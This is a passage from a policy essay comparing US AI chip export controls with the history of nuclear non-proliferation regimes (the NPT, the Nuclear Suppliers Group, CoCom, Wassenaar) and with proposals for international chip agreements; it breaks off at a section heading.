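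The auditors found that American policymakers had not expected such a strong foreign reaction. Governments objected that the Act was unilateral and retroactive, and that it undermined the NPT by demanding more than the treaty did. West Germans felt their country was being penalised for being a non-nuclear-weapon state with an advanced industry. They had distrusted American supply since 1974, when the United States abruptly stopped taking new orders for enrichment. Japan considered parts of the Act onerous and wanted terms at least as good as Europe's. Even Australia, whose own export rules were stricter, thought the United States relied too much on its own influence and too little on the IAEA.

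Their resistance was selective, however. NPT members already met the requirement for full-scope safeguards. Europeans and Japanese fought the demand for control over reprocessing, which had no basis in the treaty. This is some evidence that governments tolerate supplier controls more readily when they have agreed to the underlying rule. It is not conclusive, because the safeguards requirement also required nothing new of treaty members, whereas the limits on reprocessing threatened expensive plants. Japan signed a new agreement in 1987 and Euratom in 1995, and both obtained long-term advance consent to reprocess.

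### An evaluation to calm the buyers

Carter had anticipated some of this trouble. In April 1977, months before Congress passed the Act, he proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which buyers and sellers would study together how to produce nuclear power without spreading the means to make bombs. He meant it to fix two weaknesses of the London guidelines, which buyers had no part in writing and which gave the countries that accepted them no assurance of getting fuel.

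The evaluation began with a conference in Washington in October 1977. Over two years its eight working groups held 61 meetings, with 519 experts from 46 countries, according to *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980). Carter had put off commercial reprocessing in the United States, and his officials hoped the experts would see little need for it elsewhere.

The experts agreed only in part. The US government's *INFCE Status Report* (1979) listed as a gain for the United States the finding that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic advantages. It listed as a loss the grossly exaggerated expectations of nuclear growth, which made plutonium look more necessary. Stewart concludes that the evaluation found no technical fix for proliferation and did not show that reprocessing was useless.

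The evaluation was more useful as diplomacy. Euratom could resume buying fuel without conceding anything by saying it was waiting for the results. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart that the evaluation had also postponed the dispute over full-scope safeguards. It did not give buyers the assurance of supply they wanted. An IAEA committee later took up that question, and GAO reported that the United States appeared to be a "lukewarm" participant.

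### Authority borrowed from the treaty

*Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls* (Hibbs, 2013) traces multilateral nuclear export controls back to Article III of the treaty. A supplier that insisted on inspections could say it was enforcing a rule that almost every buyer's government had ratified. In the late 1970s Pakistan was buying parts for uranium centrifuges in Europe, and in 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components. It took the proposal to the Zangger Committee because that body, unlike the London group, "draws its authority from formal commitments" by the treaty's signatories, and because developing countries would find it harder to attack as a club of nuclear haves.

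Article III covers only equipment made especially for nuclear use, so the Zangger Committee could do little about general-purpose goods. This was a problem for Britain, where Pakistan had been buying inverters, devices that regulate electric current. Centrifuges need them, but so do lifts and many other machines. Suppliers agreed on systematic controls for such dual-use goods only in 1992, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. An AI accelerator has many civilian uses, so it has much more in common with an inverter than with a reactor core. Article III therefore gives least support to the nuclear controls that most resemble chip controls.

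The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to keep some distance from the NPT. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British at the time that the link to the treaty had made the Zangger arrangements unacceptable to France, and that looser wording might have been wiser. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* is generous in presenting the London meetings as an effort to interpret the treaty's Article III consistently.

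The nuclear suppliers moved closer to the NPT in the 1990s. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had called on them to require full-scope safeguards, which would end the advantage of states outside the treaty. The suppliers adopted the requirement for significant new exports in 1992, when France was about to join the NPT. Hibbs dates the link between the suppliers' rules and the treaty to 1995, when the treaty's parties endorsed the same condition at their extension conference.

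The history of full-scope safeguards is the best evidence for defenders of chip controls. The United States imposed these safeguards on its own in 1978, and by 1995 they had become a common rule, with the support of the states they had been imposed on. But the rule required almost nothing new of those states, and it protected them from neighbours that had stayed outside the treaty. Brazil or Malaysia would gain much less if every exporter adopted the American chip rules.

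### The exception for India

The link lasted until September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the urging of the United States, exempted India from the full-scope requirement. India had not joined the NPT and was still making nuclear weapons. It agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection, which supporters of the deal considered a gain. India could now buy reactors and fuel from the same suppliers as Egypt or Indonesia, which had renounced nuclear weapons. The United States later supported full Indian membership of the group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012).

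Hibbs sees the exemption as a further move away from basing nuclear trade controls on the treaty. He also criticises China for disregarding the guidelines by exporting reactors to Pakistan, another state outside the NPT. Meanwhile the group kept tightening its rules for everyone else, and in 2011 it added to the conditions on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Hibbs reports that many developing countries will not accept further restrictions unless the advanced states keep their promises on peaceful technology and disarmament.

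Hibbs considers two remedies. All states could negotiate a treaty on nuclear trade, but the talks might fail, and the existing controls might lose authority while they went on. He gives more space to gradual steps, such as a formal commitment by the suppliers that reflects Article IV. He makes a stronger case that the controls cause resentment than that the resentment has practical effects. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, more than three times as many as in 1978, and few countries have openly abandoned its standards. The damage would be hard to count because it would consist of things governments decline to do, such as searching a suspicious shipment.

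### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls can also work for decades without a treaty. The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later China. Its lists came to include computers. Members generally needed each other's agreement to sell a listed item to a target country, and the targets had no say. France belonged to CoCom, but in the 1970s its officials did not want the nuclear suppliers to become anything like it.

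CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each government decides for itself what to license. In an essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Shivam Kumar cites the change as an example of progress because Wassenaar includes more states, publishes its lists and reviews them regularly.

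However, Wassenaar's wider membership makes it harder to add new controls, because additions to its lists require consensus. Russia, a member, has effectively blocked new controls on advanced semiconductors since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI notes that Russia's reported vetoes have led to calls for new mechanisms. The United States has acted on its own and in coordination with governments such as the Netherlands and Japan, an approach some analysts call "Wassenaar-minus-one".

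Some obstacles would remain even if Russia left. Under Wassenaar's founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, but the chip controls mainly target China. France used the same consensus rule to delay the nuclear suppliers' adoption of full-scope safeguards for about sixteen years. Washington accepted that delay because it could not control the nuclear trade without France, but it needs partners much less for chips.

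### How many sellers have to agree

Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

Suppose, for illustration, that each manufacturer has a 95 per cent chance of refusing a forbidden order and decides independently. With *n* manufacturers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows.

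| Manufacturers | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 59 | 5% |

A buyer needs only one seller, so if an item has 59 makers, at least one will almost certainly sell unless governments coordinate their controls. Chip companies do not decide independently whether to sell, because the foreign direct product rule lets the US government restrict sales by firms in several countries at once. This makes prohibited sales by manufacturers even rarer, although it does not stop smugglers from reselling chips.

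Belfield's nuclear figures cover dual-use items such as machine tools, and parts of the nuclear trade used to be far more concentrated. In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium used by power stations outside the communist countries. Europeans were already planning their own plants, and when the United States refused new orders in 1974, other customers had a reason to support those plants. By 1981 GAO expected a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity within a few years. A French official had warned that denying technology may push countries to develop it themselves. China is now trying to do this with chips, which are harder to make.

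### Which precedent fits

| Control | Who sets the terms | Basis in a treaty | What a buyer can do to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger list | Suppliers in the NPT | Article III | Accept inspection of the import |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Suppliers, by consensus | Partial | Accept full-scope safeguards, but with no assurance of enrichment technology |
| 1978 Act | US Congress | Partial | Accept full-scope safeguards and American consent to reprocessing |
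| CoCom | United States and allies | None | Nothing general, for a target country |
| Wassenaar | 42 members, by consensus | None | Satisfy each exporting government |
| November 2026 chip rule | US government | None | Obtain a licence or qualify for an exemption |

For China, the chip controls are closest to CoCom. Both restrict a rival's access to technology, and neither specifies a commitment that would end the restriction. For Malaysia or Brazil, they are more like nuclear suppliers' conditions on resale, since the United States mainly wants the chips to stay where it sent them. The United States introduced the controls much as it did the 1978 Act. Both times, it alone changed the terms for customers who had already built plants or data centres, and its allies learned the details when everyone else did.

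As defenders of chip controls argue, exporters can restrict a technology for decades without the buyers' consent. But the nuclear record is weaker evidence that buyers will accept any terms. Buyers accepted inspections, which most had already promised to allow. When the United States demanded more, Euratom waited out a three-month embargo and India found another supplier.

A Malaysian company that loses its licence for accelerators is in a weaker position than India was in 1982, because its main alternative is Chinese chips, which are scarce. The United States can therefore insist on terms that its nuclear customers refused, as long as its lead in chips lasts.

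## Whether acceptance of the nuclear treaty carries over to chips

A lead in chips may be enough to make foreign buyers comply with chip controls. The NPT won acceptance, which is harder to get than compliance. Governments signed and ratified it and kept attending its conferences, even while complaining that it was unfair. In more than fifty years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Whether governments will be as patient with chip controls depends on why they were patient with the treaty, and scholars offer several explanations that lead to different forecasts.

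### Why states joined an unequal treaty

The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* follows the usual account, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for promises of disarmament and civilian technology. Argentina fits this account because it thought little of the promises, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed" and stayed out until 1995. The members' behavior is harder to explain this way, since they stayed when disarmament talks stalled and made the treaty permanent in 1995.

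Each state may instead have accepted limits because its neighbours did too. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and intend to do, and gives states more to lose by cheating. A government then has less reason to start a weapons programme just in case its rival has one. The two-state example works the same way, but this reasoning explains less about why Iceland or Jamaica joined, since neither had a neighbour likely to build a bomb.

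Other scholars emphasise pressure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the United States and the Soviet Union behaved like a cartel. The spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted politics within their alliances, so they colluded to coerce some states into compliance. This was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily under a bargain. Coe and Vaynman find support in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States a larger role in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), which follows Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba. In her account, governments with close ties to the American-led order needed little persuasion, while others held out for inducements or had to be pressured.

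Finally, most states may have given up very little by renouncing the bomb. Just over thirty have ever explored nuclear weapons, and about 160 never have. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat and is strong enough, or well enough protected, to complete it. The book opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." But a government with no use for a bomb can still object to signing away the option, and Brazil refused to join the treaty until 1998.

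### Measuring the treaty's effect

If states that signed the treaty went without nuclear weapons only because they didn't want them, the treaty changed little. That is hard to test, because states that don't want nuclear weapons are also the most willing to sign.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and all join the treaty. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so that half of the tempted states pursue a bomb among members and non-members alike. Then 5 of the 90 members pursue one, or about 6 per cent, against 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50 per cent. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty had cut proliferation by almost nine-tenths.

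Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record with other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for that when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that ratifying the treaty had reduced proliferation.

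CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* is more doubtful that statistics can settle the matter, and the thirteen quantitative studies it discusses reached mixed results. One difficulty is that nearly every state has joined, so there are hardly any non-members to compare. India, Pakistan and Israel are also unusual in ways other than their absence from the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu's method is better than a simple comparison, but a government's record with trade or human rights treaties may be a poor guide to how much it fears its neighbour.

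Their result, if right, counts against the view that only low demand mattered. It doesn't show whether promises, neighbours or pressure were responsible. People who worked on the problem often credit several causes. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, Robert Einhorn, a former American official, lists the norm against proliferation, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions.

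### What to expect for chips

If promises won acceptance for the NPT, chip controls should meet more resistance than the treaty did, since they come with no general promise. It would also follow that excluded governments will claim a right to the technology, and that those with a deal, such as the UAE, will help enforce the rules more readily than those without one.

If states accepted the treaty mainly because their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons, chip controls should attract little support on their own merits, because Malaysia is no safer when Indonesia has fewer AI chips. Each government would probably seek better terms for itself, and might even gain if its neighbour failed to get them.

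An explanation based on pressure predicts that governments will comply in proportion to how much they depend on the United States, whatever they think of the rules. It also predicts that pressure will fail if Washington has to apply it to too many countries. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's argument makes this clearer. Let *n* be the number of states that could undermine the controls, *v* the share that comply voluntarily, *k* the cost of coercing one of the others, and *b* what full compliance is worth to the enforcer. Enforcement pays if

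(1 − *v*) × *n* × *k* < *b*.

Suppose full compliance would justify coercing 20 states, but no more. If 190 states could build a bomb or help someone else to, more than 89 per cent of them must comply voluntarily. For AI chips, the number of states that matter may be far smaller. If it is only the 32 countries that have data centres suitable for advanced AI, the required share falls to just under 38 per cent. So Washington can rely on pressure more heavily for chips than the superpowers could for bombs. The required share rises as more countries build data centres, or if smugglers can use countries that have none.

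But Coe and Vaynman's theory applies only if both superpowers take part. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together, whereas China, the second power in AI, is the main target of the chip controls. Other governments that resent the controls can therefore turn to China as a powerful ally, though it does not yet have many chips to sell.

The remaining explanation is that most states accepted the treaty because they gave up little by doing so. If so, most of the world should be indifferent to chip controls for now, since countries without large data centres lose little when Washington restricts the chips used in them. Resistance should come from countries that have such data centres or plan to build them, and it should spread as people use more AI, whereas demand for nuclear weapons never grew in that way.

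### China's resolutions at the United Nations

Since 2021 China has sponsored General Assembly resolutions on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses", which object to export controls that obstruct civilian technology. Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*, describes the 2021 resolution as China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years. It received 78 votes in favour. According to SIPRI, the second received 94 in 2022 and the third received 105 in 2024, when 27 other states co-sponsored it.

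Fifteen states that had not supported the 2022 text voted for the 2024 one. The most important was Brazil, which had abstained in 2022 and had recently chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Four states that had supported the 2022 text did not support the new one, and Argentina, which had abstained in 2022, voted against it.

China borrowed much of the wording of the UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) from the NPT. The resolution recognises the "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article IV of the NPT gives the treaty's parties a similar right, but only for nuclear energy; the resolution extends it to every state and to technology in general. It also notes with concern "undue and increasing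 restrictions on exports", including unilateral coercive measures that breach international law.

The 2024 text refers to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to the arrangements through which exporters coordinate their controls, but it doesn't mention chips or AI. A government might vote for it because of American chip rules, or because of sanctions, a refused shipment of laboratory equipment, or an old grievance against the nuclear suppliers. SIPRI thinks national controls and Western sanctions may have mattered more to the text's supporters than the exporters' arrangements did.

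In November 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee also voted separately on two paragraphs of the text. One contained the complaint about export restrictions, and the other encouraged further talks and suggested that states might draw up guiding principles.

| | Export restrictions | Talks and guiding principles | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | For | For | For |
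| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | For | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore, UAE | Abstained | For | For |
| Mexico | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Argentina | Against | Against | Against |
| All votes (for, against, abstained) | 87, 53, 22 | 94, 53, 17 | 102, 53, 25 |

All five countries that BIS singled out two years later voted for the whole text. But Brazil and Singapore did not vote for the paragraph that came closest to accusing the United States, so their support for the whole text is weaker evidence of anger about export controls than it seems. China had also softened a demand in the 2022 text that the exporters' arrangements be open to all states. That may have made it easier for Brazil, which already belonged to some of those arrangements, to vote in favour.

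### The argument over "undue" restrictions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepts in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) that states may restrict dual-use technology to protect their security. It objects to the extent of the restrictions and to developing countries having no part in writing them. It also answers an American argument that controls cover less than 1 per cent of world trade and that officials refuse only a small percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that this 1 per cent includes the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refusals affect developing countries. The first reply is good and applies well to accelerators, but the working paper gives no figures for the second.

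China borrows from the treaty's bargain but departs from it on where the right to nuclear energy comes from. Under Article IV, a state has that right only if it keeps its promise not to seek weapons. The Chinese ministry writes that the right to peaceful use is "not a byproduct" of fulfilling non-proliferation obligations, and derives it from the right to development instead. On that view, a government could demand technology without accepting inspections or any other limit. It is unclear what exporters would receive in return.

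Opponents see the resolutions as an attack on controls that protect everyone. *United Nations General Assembly*, a statement by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, rejects the claims that the restrictions are undue and break international law. At the 2022 debate, the Czech delegate said on behalf of the EU that the Secretary-General's report contained no evidence of excessive controls, according to the UN's *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. The Chinese ministry cites the same report for its "many specific examples" of undue restrictions. Both can be partly right, because the report included governments' views, and a restriction that one government considers undue may seem reasonable to another.

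The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 3 December 2026 (4 December in Beijing). In Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says the resolution received a high number of votes but does not give the count. He links it to the rapid development of AI and a widening gap between rich and poor countries, and condemns attempts to build a technological "iron curtain".

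The vote is poor evidence of how governments reacted to the new chip rule, even though it came two weeks after the rule took effect. The disarmament committee had approved the text at the end of October (Yicai, *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*, 2026), before BIS announced the rule, and governments usually vote the same way in the full Assembly as they did in committee.

### How much the votes reveal

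The resolutions don't bind anyone, so a government gives up little by supporting one. Many of the supporters also run export controls based on the lists that the exporters' arrangements publish. SIPRI found few signs that the votes had affected the work of those arrangements, and China still takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths that covered sales between foreign companies, much like the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended them a month later in a truce with the United States.

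A country's vote at the UN also had little to do with how the United States treated it. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland joined the United States in opposing the 2024 resolution, but two months later the AI Diffusion Rule placed all four in its middle tier. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar supported the resolution, which did not stop them from later negotiating some of the largest chip deals.

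Chip controls lack the legitimacy that the rule on full-scope safeguards gained when the NPT's parties endorsed it. No comparable body has endorsed chip controls, and more than half of the UN's members have voted for a text that criticises export restrictions in general.

### A vote on AI governance

On 25 November 2026 another General Assembly committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft affirmed that the UN should bring countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development, and it supported an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

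This was a vote about where governments should discuss AI. The draft did not concern military AI, and the reported debate was not about chips or export controls. Much of the opposition was procedural. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objection was procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies.

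Two of the reasons delegates gave do bear on chip controls, and both were about having a voice. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in setting the rules for AI, as well as in creating and using it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue. It pointed out that a government gains little from a seat at a meeting if it cannot afford to send experts.

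The draft received 26 fewer votes than China's resolution had in 2024. Russia's sponsorship probably put some governments off, and the dispute over procedure gave others a reason to abstain. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that developing countries will act as a bloc on AI.

### Europe and India respond to the tiers

Governments have also had to respond to American rules that affected their own supply of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in its middle tier. On the day the United States announced the rule in January 2025, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič publicly expressed concern. They argued that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's own interest, and that the United States should see Europe as an economic opportunity instead of a security risk.

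The EU commissioners objected to where Washington had ranked some member states, but did not dispute that it could rank countries. West Germany and Italy made a similar complaint about the NPT in 1967, but they could refuse to sign the treaty, while the EU could only try to persuade the next US administration.

India reacted more quietly. It had little immediate reason to protest, since the shared computing facility its government announced that month would have about 18,700 AI processors, well under the cap of about 50,000 H100s. India had rejected its classification under the NPT for decades, but it began negotiating over chips within weeks. In February 2025 Prime Minister Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India.

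### Permits and prosecutions in South-East Asia

Singapore has been the most explicit about what it will and will not enforce. In February 2025, minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take account of any that applied to their business. Singapore does enforce the controls that exporting states have agreed among themselves.

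Days later, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of lying to the suppliers about who would use the equipment, which had gone on to Malaysia. Officials valued the servers in the wider case at about $390 million. The charges helped Washington, but they rested on Singapore's own law against deception, so the government could act against a suspected diversion without accepting that American export law applied in Singapore.

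Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for anyone exporting American AI chips from the country or moving them through it. Companies have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. In March the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, had said that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. Earlier in July, news had broken that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

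The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to avoid those restrictions. Nicholas Miller described a similar pattern for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argued that the threat of American sanctions alone deterred countries that depended on the United States. Washington imposed sanctions mostly on countries that had already decided they could bear them, which made sanctions in general look less effective than they were.

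Malaysia also gave up little by the measures it chose. The permit applied only to chips leaving the country, so Malaysian data centres could keep earning money by renting computing power to Chinese customers, which American rules allowed at the time. Washington still added Malaysia to the licence-required countries in November 2026. Malaysia had done much of what Washington asked but, unlike a reactor buyer that accepts full-scope safeguards, it had met no condition that could exempt it.

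### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

Singapore again chose to negotiate after the November 2026 rule. Gibson (2026), in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*, reports that Singapore had begun talks with the United States about "trusted access" for its companies, and that Brazil said it was monitoring developments. Gibson draws on comments by Nigel Green, the head of a financial advisory firm, and wrongly says the licence requirement applies to data centre operators that export chips, so the report is weak evidence of official policy. The rule was also only sixteen days old on 5 December.

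Green expects the countries that settle with Washington fastest to attract most of the next data centres. If he is right, each government has a reason to reach a deal before the others. South-East Asia is spending close to $30 billion on data centres, and Malaysia has about 40 per cent of the region's planned capacity. An agreement between Singapore and Washington could draw investment away from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the border. Under the NPT, by contrast, a neighbour's signature made a state more secure.

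For Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, events before the rule are still the better evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai company to use. The deal was lawful, but those chips together have more than six times the computing power at which a data centre with Chinese customers now needs a licence. A government that accepts the new rule therefore gives up real income from this kind of business.

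### What smuggling reveals about governments

Smugglers have moved many chips to China despite the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and said that 400 older A100 chips had got through. The next month they announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

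The nuclear record suggests that these cases may not mean South-East Asian governments reject the controls. In October 2003 American and European officials seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and traced them to a factory in Malaysia that had made them for the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had not rejected any of its rules, but it lacked a law that could have caught the shipment. It passed one, the Strategic Trade Act, in 2010, and its 2025 permit requirement for AI chips is based on that act.

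Some of the responsibility for smuggling also lies in the United States. Several of those charged in the American cases lived there and bought the chips from American sellers. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department had deliberately ignored smuggling, and interprets the November rule as an attempt to look tough.

The US government has also changed its view of which sales are harmful. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers in 2026, about six times the median estimate of what smugglers delivered in 2024. Malaysian customs officers may wonder why they should search containers for H200s when the same chips can go to China with an American licence and a 25 per cent fee. The NPT's rules have been steadier, and they did not allow a state to buy a bomb by paying a tariff.

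### Which explanations fit

Pressure and inducements best explain how these governments behaved. Singapore, Malaysia and India all depend on American suppliers, and all negotiated or cooperated without a treaty or a promise of equal treatment. None of their responses shows the kind of reassurance that states gained from their neighbours' membership of the NPT, and the competition for data centres is evidence against it.

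Opposition to the chip controls has been mild because they have cost countries little. Most countries have no large data centres, and Malaysia's permit did not affect its profitable rental business. The November 2026 rule is a harder test because it affects that business directly. If Malaysia enforces the rule as vigorously as the permit, American pressure will look more important than it does now in explaining the mild opposition, and low cost less important.

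The idea that governments accept controls in exchange for promises fits what they say much better than what they do. They use Article IV's language at the UN and ask for a part in writing the rules, but they have cooperated without a promise. A weaker version may still be right, that governments that received no promise do only the minimum, and only while Washington is monitoring them. Singapore's distinction between American rules and internationally agreed ones supports this version. The evidence so far does not show whether a government does the minimum out of resentment or because it has few customs officers.

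Governments can therefore be expected to acquiesce in chip controls, complying with rules they consider unfair as long as they need American chips. The NPT achieved more than this. A member that felt cheated still had reasons to comply, even without pressure from a superpower, because both it and its neighbours had committed to the treaty.

Some of the apparent success of chip controls also comes from companies complying out of self-interest. When a Taiwanese seller refuses an order, or a Malaysian data centre turns away a Chinese customer, it is usually afraid of losing access to the American market. Its government may disapprove of the rule but do nothing about it. Refused chip orders are therefore weaker evidence of a government's policy than compliance with the NPT, which bound governments themselves.

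Chip controls also have only a four-year record to compare with the treaty's more than five decades, and the rules have changed almost every year. In March 1974, when the NPT had been in force for four years, West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed but not ratified it, and France, China, India and Brazil had not signed. Two months later India exploded a nuclear device. West Germany and Italy still ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, although an observer in 1974 might reasonably have expected it to fail. By the time they ratified, the three countries had seen the detailed inspection terms and could judge what membership would require of them. Malaysia and Brazil cannot yet judge what the chip rules will require, since BIS may revise the latest one after comments close in January.

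## Proposals to add a bargain to chip controls

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed replacing rules that BIS can revise at will with agreements that other countries could join. Most of these proposals borrow from the NPT, but from different parts of it. *Chips for Peace* adopts its promise of help, the Secure Chips Agreement adopts its conditions for supply, and *Superintelligence Strategy* adopts little more than its limits on sharing technology. A draft treaty from late 2025 goes further than the NPT by limiting both the United States and China from the start.

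### Chips for Peace

In his December 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, President Eisenhower offered to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would found a group, since they account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the group's three commitments.

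Each member would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to common standards aimed only at preventing catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. National law would still govern models without dangerous capabilities. Members that stood to gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would jointly keep high-risk systems from non-members through export controls on chips, and perhaps on large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

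O'Keefe makes the duty to share more specific than Article IV of the NPT by listing what a country might choose from: cheaper access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local specialists, or cash. He wants recipients to lead in drafting these terms. He notes that some people in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's fell short. His plan may also have to compete with Chinese offers of technology that come with fewer conditions.

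A central organisation would publish the safety standards and send experts to check on members, who would also review one another. O'Keefe expects the United States and other influential members to use their intelligence services as well. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. He thinks the group might at first resemble CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, but with procedures to restrain its strongest members from acting alone. Under such procedures, Malaysia could at least have argued its case before a change like the one BIS made in November 2026.

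O'Keefe also warns that a state might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep what it had received. American officials had the same worry about the NPT in 1968.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether governments applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation the agency had certified. The agreement needs the active support of just five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

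Under Belfield's agreement, Malaysia would pass a law on risky training runs, let the agency monitor how it applied the law, and track the advanced chips on its territory. Its companies could then import chips. A country that lost its certificate could earn it back. This arrangement is much closer to Article III of the NPT than BIS's licensing is.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

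1. Exporting countries give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal.
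4. Exporting countries withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency's system.

The order of the phases favours the suppliers. The first three phases make existing export controls easier to enforce, and Belfield recommends them partly for that reason. The certificate that would entitle a country to chips comes only in the last phase. A government that helped with the registry could therefore strengthen the controls and receive nothing in return.

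Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to do without American chips, it would create a hierarchy that critics could call as unfair as the NPT's, and China might see it as hostile. On the first, he answers that the existing controls already create the same incentives and that smuggling is relatively small. A later median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 makes the claim about smuggling harder to defend. On hierarchy, he replies only that the controls already affect the whole world and will continue, so critics should compare his agreement with those controls rather than with free trade. This reply has some merit, because a published condition is better for Malaysia than an official's discretion.

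He answers that his agreement would offer China a path to chips, which the controls did not. But he also expects the agency to consist of American allies, so China would have to seek a certificate from a body it had not been invited to join.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

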